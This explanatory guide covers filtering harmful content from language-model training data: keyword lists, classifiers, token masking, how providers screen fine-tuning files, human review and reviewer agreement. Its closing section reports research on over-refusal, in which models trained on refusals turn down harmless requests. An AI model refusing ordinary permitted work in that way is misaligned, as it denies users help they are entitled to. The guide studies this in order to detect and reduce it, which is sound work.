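The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. That left 868. They also ran a "cloze" version, which doesn't show the model the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

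Random guessing scores 25% on either version. MMLU is a broad test of school and university subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading:

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
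| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The rows with a classifier appear to use the 0.0105 threshold, so they don't show what happens when a filter removes only 0.94% of the data.

Every filter brought the cloze score close to chance, and adding the classifier made little difference. Using the classifier in both stages of training raised the general average by 1.8 points over the list alone. More than half of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model did no better on that test than the model trained with the list alone. Each row describes a single model, so differences of a point or two may be luck.

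Filtering with the list alone removed millions of harmless documents but lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points, which is an argument against using a classifier. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers wrote that the result moved them towards thinking that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

The removed text gives some reason for doubt. The researchers published random samples of midtraining documents that had failed both the list and the classifier. These include a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. The researchers accept that their false positive rate is probably high. A model trained without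 such documents might know less about how the pandemic affected trade or sport, but the tests in the table probably would not detect that loss.

They also limited the damage by replacing the documents they removed. In the third row of the table, the replacements were documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the share of science in the data stayed about the same. A developer can do this with fine-tuning data too, for example by adding more first-aid answers that the classifier has approved.

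The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio after the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens from the harmful papers. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text, stopped working after much less fine-tuning. But the filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up the information it lacked.

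These results apply only partly to fine-tuning data. The experiments covered one subject, used models without ordinary instruction training, and tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that filtering may work for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning data mainly shapes such tendencies.

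### What the classifier costs

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its most compute-intensive two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Just over half of that went to generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. Running the finished classifier on the keyword hits used about 0.25% of the model's training computation. The researchers left out the keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors, because they considered its computation negligible.

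Without the keyword list, the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents. If the unflagged documents were as long as the flagged ones, the classifier's share would have been roughly 3%, which is still small but amounts to a lot of money on a large training run.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates the processor time that filtering took. The filtering run used 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. The share may be this high because the processors spent much of the filtering run waiting for data.

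For fine-tuning data, the saving hardly matters. A classifier of this size could probably read 200,000 short examples in under an hour on one graphics processor, so the developer can run it on the unflagged examples as well. Suppose it finds 100 of the 200 missed examples in the invented dataset and wrongly flags 0.5% of the unflagged safe ones, or about 940. Overall recall rises from 85.5% to 90.5%, while precision falls from 63% to 48%. The higher recall is worth the lower precision if someone will check the flagged examples, but that is doubtful if the developer deletes them all.

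The keyword list is still useful in this arrangement because it shows which word caused a hit and lets the developer use a lower classifier threshold for examples with hits than for the rest. Using the list as the only first step makes more sense when the classifier is a large commercial model and the developer pays for every token it reads.

### Anthropic's comparison of methods

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave most of them an F1 score:

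| Method | How it judges a document | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about harmful content | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller language model learns from labelled documents | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | A program compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict the document | Lower |
| FastText | A simple program learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words | Lower |
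| Name matching | A program measures the density of listed hazardous names | Not scored |

Name matching is the closest of these methods to a keyword filter, and it used the least compute. The researchers did not score it because they had designed the list to catch only some kinds of harm. Like other filters that limit the share of listed words, it can miss one dangerous paragraph in a long document because that paragraph barely raises the share.

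Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the researchers used the smaller fine-tuned classifier for that. In one of two combinations they also tried, a document was flagged if either the classifier or name matching flagged it. This did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with the listed names.

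The other combination added the prompted classifier as a further step. It scored higher than any other method on the test documents, but the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test documents were too unlike real pretraining data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them, the harmless ones as answers to ordinary science questions and the harmful ones as answers to questions about weapons. It was also the model used as the prompted classifier, which may have inflated its score.

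A high score on synthetic examples did not show that the classifier would make good decisions about real documents. A developer who adds a classifier to a keyword filter should label a few hundred real hits and measure the classifier on those, including the hits it releases. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents that their filter flagged and found them to be harmful, but checking only flagged documents cannot show what a filter lets through.

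They chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own for the final filter. It reduced the model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. By the same calculation, the keyword list alone in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions and all of it on the cloze version. A crude list can therefore have a large effect when its makers accept losing 8% of the data. The two projects used different models and questions, so these results don't show that the keyword list is the better filter.

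### Deleting, rewriting or masking

A developer who has confirmed a hit still has to decide what to do with the example. Deletion is simple and easy to record, but in the invented dataset it would remove 2,700 examples, 990 of them safe.

Rewriting suits fine-tuning data better than pretraining data, because the developer can keep the prompt and replace only the response. For example, if a user asks for help poisoning a neighbour's dog and the response names a substance and a dose, the developer can keep the request and replace the response with a refusal, which makes the example useful for safety training.

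Doing this automatically is risky, though. If a program turned all 2,700 confirmed hits into refusals, 990 of them would be refusals of harmless requests, possibly including the one from the owner whose dog has eaten rat poison. Deleting that example would only remove a good answer, but rewriting it as a refusal would also train the model to give a bad one. The program should therefore be able to leave an example unchanged or write a helpful answer, and someone should read a sample of the results. The developer also has to exempt the new examples from the keyword filter.

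One argument for keeping some trace of harmful text is that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed this in 2025, after experiments in which filtering toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data sometimes made their models easier to trick into unsafe answers, even after safety training.

*Deep Ignorance* tested a more aggressive form of rewriting. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the harmful biology papers with false information, subtle in one version and very obvious in another, and added the results to the midtraining data. They expected this to suppress dangerous knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

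A third option is to keep the document and stop the model from learning selected parts of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on pretraining data. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring subject worth keeping. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, and they tried two ways of dealing with the medical ones:

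- **Masking:** the model reads the token, but training does not reward it for predicting the token.
- **Removal:** a neutral marker also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

The classifier has to mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter", while a keyword filter would match only "catheter". It also has to use context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

Filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The gap grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It needed about 1/30 to match document-filtered models of that size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

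Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. After document filtering, a model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Token removal probably helped because a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not. The same models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so token removal would not help a developer who wants answers about first aid but not about lethal doses.

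The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

These results may not hold for 200,000 prompts and responses. Many fine-tuning programs already mask the prompt, so that the model learns to write only the response. Masking part of the response as well could make sense for a long chemistry answer with one dangerous step. But the model would still learn the sentences that lead up to the masked step, and there is no reason to keep any part of a short answer about poisoning a dog.

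### How fine-tuning services screen customers' files

When developers fine-tune a company's model through an online service, their data has to pass a filter they do not control. OpenAI and Microsoft have checked the customer's data before training and the fine-tuned model afterwards.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

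Most public information about OpenAI's check of uploaded files comes from customers' complaints on its developer forum. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic training a model to classify political discourse quotes the rejection message. According to the message, the file may contain "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies, or it may be an attempt to make the model produce such output. The academic's examples included crude language and political argument, and OpenAI had accepted the same task for an older model.

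*Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a file that OpenAI rejected even though its public moderation service had earlier flagged hardly anything in the data. The post asks whether OpenAI adds up the risk across all the examples. *Fine-tuning blocked*, by another customer, complains that OpenAI had never clearly explained what triggers a rejection. Outsiders can't inspect these files, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

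However, a limit on the number of flagged examples would penalise large datasets. After the two-stage filter, the invented dataset has 197,010 safe examples and 290 unsafe ones. If the service's classifier catches 95% of unsafe examples and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, it will flag about 2,250 examples, and 88% of them will be safe. A limit on the share of examples flagged would not penalise large datasets, but it would still mostly count safe examples flagged by mistake.

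The check of the finished model is better documented. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a threshold for how many of the model's outputs must pass. If the model misses any threshold, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can then change the data and train again. This check can catch harmful behaviour that no single training example reveals, but its result can vary even when the data stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that one model passed but a second, trained on the same data with the same settings, failed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this.

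In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft explains that its Azure service automatically checks training data when a customer imports it. If the service finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, the customer pays nothing, and a message lists the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If training succeeds, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

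The message can also point to particular lines in the file, which makes the flagged examples much easier to find and judge. But the customer may have no good way to act on it. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a file that was rejected for violence. Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to build a classifier, so it could not delete them. It already had Microsoft's permission to change the content filters on a deployed model, but the check on training data still rejected the file. A developer in this position could instead fine-tune an open model on their own computers, where they would have to do all the screening themselves.

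## Sending flagged examples to human reviewers

In the invented dataset, the classifier confirms 2,700 keyword hits as unsafe, but 990 of them are safe. It also releases 90 unsafe hits. Reviewers who read the examples in full can correct many of these errors, but they are slow and expensive, and they make errors too.

Reviewers can do three separate jobs:

- decide what to do with hits that the software could not settle
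- check random samples of the kept and removed data to measure how well the whole process works
- correct the keyword list and the written guidelines when the same mistake keeps coming up

Each job needs its own selection of examples, because the uncertain hits are harder than the rest and can't replace a random sample. The random samples should cover examples without hits, hits that the classifier released, and deleted examples. Different people should do the first two jobs, as Chinese standards require, because a reviewer who has misread a guideline will probably misread it again when checking the results.

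### Which examples go to whom

A classifier gives each training example a score, so the developer can set two thresholds and send the examples that score between them to human reviewers. The system that Fei and colleagues built for school students also uses two thresholds. It blocks any question that scores above 0.92 for harm, passes any that scores 0.04 or less, and gives the language model special instructions for answering the rest.

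Suppose the classifier's scores divide the keyword hits in the invented dataset like this:

| Score | Hits | Unsafe | Safe | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| High | 1,300 | 1,235 | 65 | Software deletes the example |
| Middle | 3,400 | 545 | 2,855 | A person decides |
| Low | 7,000 | 20 | 6,980 | Software keeps the example |

If reviewers judged all 3,400 correctly, the developer would remove 1,780 unsafe examples and lose 65 safe ones. If they checked the 2,700 confirmed hits instead, they could save every safe example, but they would remove only 1,710 unsafe ones because nobody would look at the 90 that the classifier released.

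The best thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. If reviewers are always right, an example should go to a person when:

chance that the software is wrong × cost of that mistake > cost of a review

If a review costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $10, people should check every example with more than a 5% chance of error. If a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and people will have to check nearly every example in that category.

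In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) weigh the same costs to decide when a person should check a model's judgment of online content. They measure the cost of an undetected mistake by the business lost when customers leave, and put the cost of a review at about 64% of that. At that ratio, the rule above would call for a review only when the model was more likely to be wrong than right. A developer of language models should use a much higher cost for mistakes, since dangerous instructions can harm people who aren't its customers.

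The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. One flagged 85% of the harmless texts, and another, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then calculated the error rate that would remain if people reviewed the half of the texts on which each model was least confident. Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 17.3% on all the texts and 8.4% on the unreviewed half, but OLMo-2-7B's was still 24.7% on the unreviewed half. These are small models, but a developer using any classifier should label some of its highest- and lowest-scoring hits before letting software decide such cases.

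Disagreement between checks is another reason to involve a person, such as when an example contains a rare term that usually indicates harm but gets a low score from the classifier. Reviewers may also find more mistakes in one kind of verdict than in another. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people changed 11.33% of an automated judge's "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but disagreed with only 1.67% of its "safe" verdicts. Even the lower rate can matter in a large group, since it would mean about 117 mistakes among the 7,000 low-scoring hits above.

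Some examples need a specialist, because an ordinary reviewer may not know whether a dose is lethal or whether a legal answer is correct. Flagging can also be less accurate in some languages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, tested a model that labels sexually suggestive videos on TikTok. It wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% overall. A developer who finds such a gap should send more examples in that language to people who read it well.

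These considerations lead to a simple set of rules:

| Example | Who decides |
|---|---|
| High or low score, ordinary harm | Software, with random checks by people |
| Middle score | One reviewer |
| Severe category, and the checks disagree | Two reviewers working separately |
| Medicine, law, chemistry or a language the classifier handles badly | A specialist |
| Sexual content involving children, or usable instructions for weapons of mass destruction | A small authorised team |

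The last group should never enter the ordinary queue. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the categories OpenAI used for its moderation classifier. They include a separate, more severe subcategory for sexual content involving minors. With a separate label, software can divert this material before anyone opens it. Many countries restrict who may possess such material, so the developer needs legal advice and a reporting procedure before review begins.

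Each additional person who reads weapons instructions adds risk. The developer can delete these hits without reviewing each one and have an authorised expert check a small sample for false positives. Leaked passwords and medical records should also stay out of the ordinary review queue.

### How long review takes

At 60 examples an hour, reviewing all the keyword hits in the invented dataset would take one person about five weeks of full-time work:

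| Examples for review | Number | One reviewer each | Two reviewers each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All keyword hits | 11,700 | 195 hours | 390 hours |
| Hits with middle scores | 3,400 | 57 hours | 113 hours |
| Hits the classifier confirms | 2,700 | 45 hours | 90 hours |

If two reviewers disagreed on 10% of the confirmed hits, a third would need another 4.5 hours to settle them.

One minute per example is realistic for short texts. People at TikTok take 35 to 80 seconds to label a short video. In an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025), people without machine help took 54 to 72 seconds on average to choose topic labels for conversation excerpts of about 600 characters. Fine-tuning examples with several turns or a long reasoning trace will take longer. At 80 seconds each, reviewing the 11,700 hits would take 260 hours, and reviewing the 2,700 confirmed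 hits would take 60 hours.

### What a reviewer sees and records

The reviewer needs the whole example, including any instructions to the model, every turn of the conversation and the reasoning trace. The sentence containing the word "poison" may not show whether the user wants to poison a dog or save one that has been poisoned. The reviewer also needs the matched term, its position and its policy category.

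A useful record is short. For the refusal to help poison a neighbour's dog, it might read:

- Matched term: "poison", in the prompt only
- Category: injury to people or animals
- Decision: keep
- Reason: the response refuses and suggests talking to the neighbour
- Guidelines: version 4

Reviewers should judge only the response, and this instruction should appear beside the button on the form. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators (people who label data) sometimes judge the whole exchange even when told to judge only the response. In fine-tuning data, that mistake would lead reviewers to delete good refusals.

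A third label can help with text that discusses harm without encouraging it. Mendu and colleagues labelled such web pages "topical" rather than "safe" or "toxic". Their model still had difficulty classifying news reports that quote hateful statements, so guidelines for reviewers should include several examples of quotation.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested whether showing reviewers the classifier's verdict saves time. They collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people. Some participants labelled the excerpts without help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

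In the main experiment, the majority of unaided participants chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When participants could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Participants who saw the suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions helped.

The suggestions also made the labels look more reliable. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five participants agreed on 38% of the labels, compared with 8% without help. GPT-4's average F1 score, measured against the majority's labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the participants saw its text suggestions. The topics were open to interpretation, so this doesn't prove that people accepted wrong answers. But a developer who tested a classifier against labels it had suggested would partly be comparing the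 classifier with itself.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that had correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures and told them an AI had extracted the figures from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures.

Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures. Participants with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions.

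Checking an emissions table is very different from judging a conversation about suicide, but extra work probably affects people's decisions in both tasks. If reviewers must write a reason only when they overrule the filter, some will overrule it less often. The form should therefore ask for a short reason with every decision.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a review tool that makes people select a label instead of approving or rejecting the machine's choice, so agreeing and disagreeing take more similar effort. The tool still shows the machine's label, which could influence reviewers, as happened in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

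It is safer to hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has decided. The matched term can also influence a reviewer, because highlighting it draws attention to one sentence when the harm may be in another. The interface could first show the text without highlighting and save the reviewer's decision, then reveal the term and score and let the reviewer change that decision. Comparing the two decisions would show how much the term and score influence each reviewer.

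### Measuring agreement between reviewers

In a blind second review, another person labels the same example without seeing the first person's label. TikTok uses this method for sexually suggestive videos. If the two people disagree, a third labels the video and the majority label is used. For clickbait, where the rules are clearer, one person labels each video and quality checkers relabel a random sample.

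Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 keyword hits. They both call 120 unsafe and 780 safe, and they disagree on the other 100, with each calling 50 of them unsafe. They agree 90% of the time, but some of this agreement would happen by chance because both call most hits safe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each reviewer calls 17% of the hits unsafe and 83% safe. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.17 × 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.83 = 71.8% of the hits. Kappa is then:

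kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.900 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when unsafe examples are rare. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 random examples from the whole dataset. They call the same 5 unsafe and the same 985 safe, and they disagree on the other 10, with each reviewer calling 5 of those unsafe. They agree on 99% of the examples, but kappa is only about 0.49. They agree on only 5 of the 15 examples that at least one of them calls unsafe.

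Kappa does not show which reviewer is stricter. In the first example, if one reviewer had called 90 of the 100 disputed hits unsafe and the other had called the remaining 10 unsafe, kappa would still be about 0.65. The developer should also check how many of the disputed hits each reviewer called unsafe. Kappa also cannot reveal a mistake that both reviewers make, such as calling every refusal unsafe.

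Test items with known answers can catch mistakes that reviewers share. The developer mixes them into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. Adding 5% to the 2,700 confirmed hits would mean 135 test items and a little over two hours of extra work. A handful of test items per reviewer isn't enough to rank them, because a reviewer who gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

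The test items also need to be hard enough. Schroeder and colleagues chose questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed, and participants failed 11.6% of them. Such questions can identify people who aren't paying attention, but to test whether reviewers understand the guidelines, the developer needs harder items, such as a refusal that names a poison or a polite response that gives a lethal dose.

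### Why careful reviewers disagree

Published measures of agreement vary widely. Two experts working with Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for any number of reviewers. Three experts working with Fei and colleagues reached 0.87 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.241 for a dataset in which 123 people rated the harm in each of 350 conversations.

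People had tried to provoke bad responses in these adversarial conversations, many of which may have had no obvious answer. A small team of experts can also discuss its guidelines until everyone applies them the same way. That makes labels more consistent, but the team may agree on a view of harm that many users would reject.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy. If an annotator has made a mistake, more training may help. If the policy is ambiguous, someone should clarify it. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" leaves it unclear whether a teacher may quote an insult. If people hold different values, the developer has to decide openly whose view will prevail.

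If reviewers decide by majority vote, whether a flagged example stays in the data depends partly on which reviewers the developer picks. Suppose 30% of potential reviewers would call an example unsafe. If the developer picks three at random, the majority will call it unsafe about 22% of the time.

Some of these differences are between demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues trained simple models to predict individual annotators' labels and found that demographic groups had different safety priorities. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher average harm scores than men did. However, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* compared five datasets and found that demographic features had the weakest link with ratings in the safety dataset. Choosing reviewers from several groups is sensible, but it won't capture most of the variation between individuals. The developer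 should also save each person's label, because a consistent split can't be seen from the final decision alone.

Disagreements are also the most useful examples for improving the guidelines. Bachar and colleagues let their model give two kinds of uncertain answer, one for unclear evidence and one for an unclear definition. The first sends the example to a senior reviewer, and the second prompts a change to the guidelines. Human reviewers could use the same two options.

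In the invented dataset, reviewers might disagree about a response that tells a dog owner how much rat poison is lethal, with one seeing first aid and the other seeing help with killing a dog. The developer could add a rule that stating a toxic dose is acceptable when the response uses it to explain when to call a vet. Someone should then recheck earlier decisions about doses. Such changes take time. TikTok often updates its guidelines monthly, and annotators need retraining before they can label new data.

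The reasons that reviewers record can also show which terms on the keyword list need a narrower rule.

### How OpenAI used human labels in 2022

Two older accounts from OpenAI describe people correcting both false positives and missed content. Their labels mainly improved a classifier, which then made the decisions.

The first, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, concerns pretraining data for an image generator. OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions. It trained classifiers to find them, starting with a few hundred labelled images for each category.

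OpenAI had people label images that its current classifier had flagged, to reduce false positives. It looked for false negatives by training hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and identifying harmful images that these versions tended to miss. Software then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones, and people labelled those.

OpenAI preferred to remove too much, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The final filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not break its content policy. A check of the captions showed that the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight in training, which brought both changes down to about 1%.

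The second account, by Markov and colleagues, describes a text classifier for moderation. Harmful examples were hard to find because they were rare, with only 0.04% of a sample of users' prompts involving self-harm. The team therefore labelled some texts chosen at random, some with high classifier scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This captured up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling alone.

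OpenAI's auditors checked the annotators' work. Markov and colleagues found that overall agreement was a poor measure because annotators and auditors agreed on so many harmless texts. Instead, for each category, auditors reviewed 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. The first group revealed false positives, and the second helped to estimate misses. Twenty texts are too few for a precise error rate but enough to show that an annotator has misunderstood a category. The team met regularly to discuss disagreements and added examples to the instructions.

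They also looked for wrong labels in data that people had already reviewed. They split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked a random sample of the texts where the classifier and the human label disagreed. If more than 30% of the human labels in the sample were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts. At 60 texts an hour, relabelling at that error rate corrects at least 18 wrong labels an hour.

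### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now do much of this reading. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 online videos. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974. The two best models, both versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each scored 0.91 and cost $56 and $28.

The human score is probably too high, because a senior colleague measured it by checking a sample of the reviewers' decisions, which is a more lenient test than comparing them with independent labels. At TikTok, human labels for sexually suggestive videos had an F1 score of only 0.73, though that task was different and may have been harder.

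The models made some of the same mistakes as a keyword filter. Two of the six classified a video called "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content. All six made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected it.

Chen and colleagues at TikTok had a similar problem. A second or third model usually gave the same label as the first, so they added people instead. Their system accepts a model's label when its score is very high or very low, and people label the rest. The team chose the score thresholds to keep the labels at least as good as those from people alone. The system reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions.

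Newer models do better, at least on clear cases. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, about half of them harmful, from six public test sets. Kappa with the existing labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8, and kappa between the two models was 0.92. On a balanced set, a kappa of 0.89 means agreement on about 94% of the items. Hits near the edge of a developer's own policy are likely to be harder to label.

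A developer could have a strong model read all 11,700 hits and send human reviewers the ones where it disagrees with the classifier. The model should not be the one that labelled the classifier's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, Llama 3.3 70B supplied many of those labels, so using it as the reviewer could repeat its mistakes. People would still need to label random samples without seeing how the model or the classifier had labelled them.

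### Protecting reviewers from harm

Reviewers read the worst material in the dataset, often for hours at a time. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting harm to the well-being of people who moderate disturbing content.

Better filtering can reduce the total amount of harmful material that reviewers see while increasing the amount they see per hour. In the invented dataset, someone who reads all the keyword hits sees 1,800 unsafe examples in 195 hours, or about nine an hour. Someone who reads only the confirmed hits sees 1,710 in 45 hours, or 38 an hour. The classifier saves 150 hours of work, almost all of which would have been spent reading harmless examples.

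Sending people only the middle scores exposes them to less unsafe content, because software deletes the clearest cases. They see 545 unsafe examples, still at about ten an hour. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about TikTok, where automatically labelling clear cases reduces annotators' exposure to distressing videos. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag many harmless images, so the people labelling flagged images saw mostly harmless ones. Neither account includes measurements of reviewers' health.

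The developer can also vary each reviewer's work, for example by assigning severe hits in the morning and random samples of kept data, nearly all of which are harmless, in the afternoon. Reviewers should be able to refuse a category without losing pay, and the developer should limit their daily hours on the worst material and pay for counselling. Speed targets make little sense in this queue because they discourage breaks.

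Double review also means that two people have to read each harmful example. For the most distressing categories, the developer can have a second person check only a sample and any examples the first reviewer was unsure about.

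## Testing the trained model for over-refusal and lost knowledge

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, often because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a zombie process on a computer. A keyword filter could make over-refusal more likely by changing which uses of a word remain in the fine-tuning data.

Suppose "kill" appears in 300 harmless prompts that the responses answer and in 100 harmful prompts that the responses refuse. The filter deletes 240 of the harmless examples, and the developer keeps all 100 refusals as safety data. The share of "kill" prompts with a refusal rises from 25% to 62.5%:

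before filtering: 100 / (300 + 100) = 25%

after filtering: 100 / (60 + 100) = 62.5%

The word now predicts a refusal much better than before, and the model may learn to treat it as a reason to refuse.

A filter that also deletes refusals can have the opposite effect. If it removes 80% of both groups, 60 answers and 20 refusals remain. The share of refusals is 25% again, but the model has far fewer examples of how to turn down a request about killing. If a classifier then restores all the harmless examples but none of the deleted refusals, as one given only the prompt might, refusals make up 20 of 320 examples, or 6%, and the model may become less cautious. In the invented dataset of 200,000 examples, deleting every keyword hit would remove 4,800 of the 6,000 refusals.

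Before training the model, a developer can count the answers and refusals for each listed word in the unfiltered and filtered data. Large differences show which words to test, but the developer still has to test the trained model to find out whether its behaviour changed.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Fine-tuning a model on refusals can make it refuse harmless requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on data that included harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models became much safer but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

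The wording that triggers a refusal may not be on any keyword list. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording left in a harmful training prompt after someone removes the openly harmful words. Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to this leftover wording, in the models' internal representations, than those they answered. If many harmful prompts ask for "a step-by-step guide", for example, a model could become more likely to refuse requests for step-by-step guides in general. Counting refusals for each listed word would not reveal this. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies still do little to explain why models trained on correctly labelled data refuse harmless requests.

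*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about individual words. Kim and Kim divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful queries, varying only the responses to the harmful queries.

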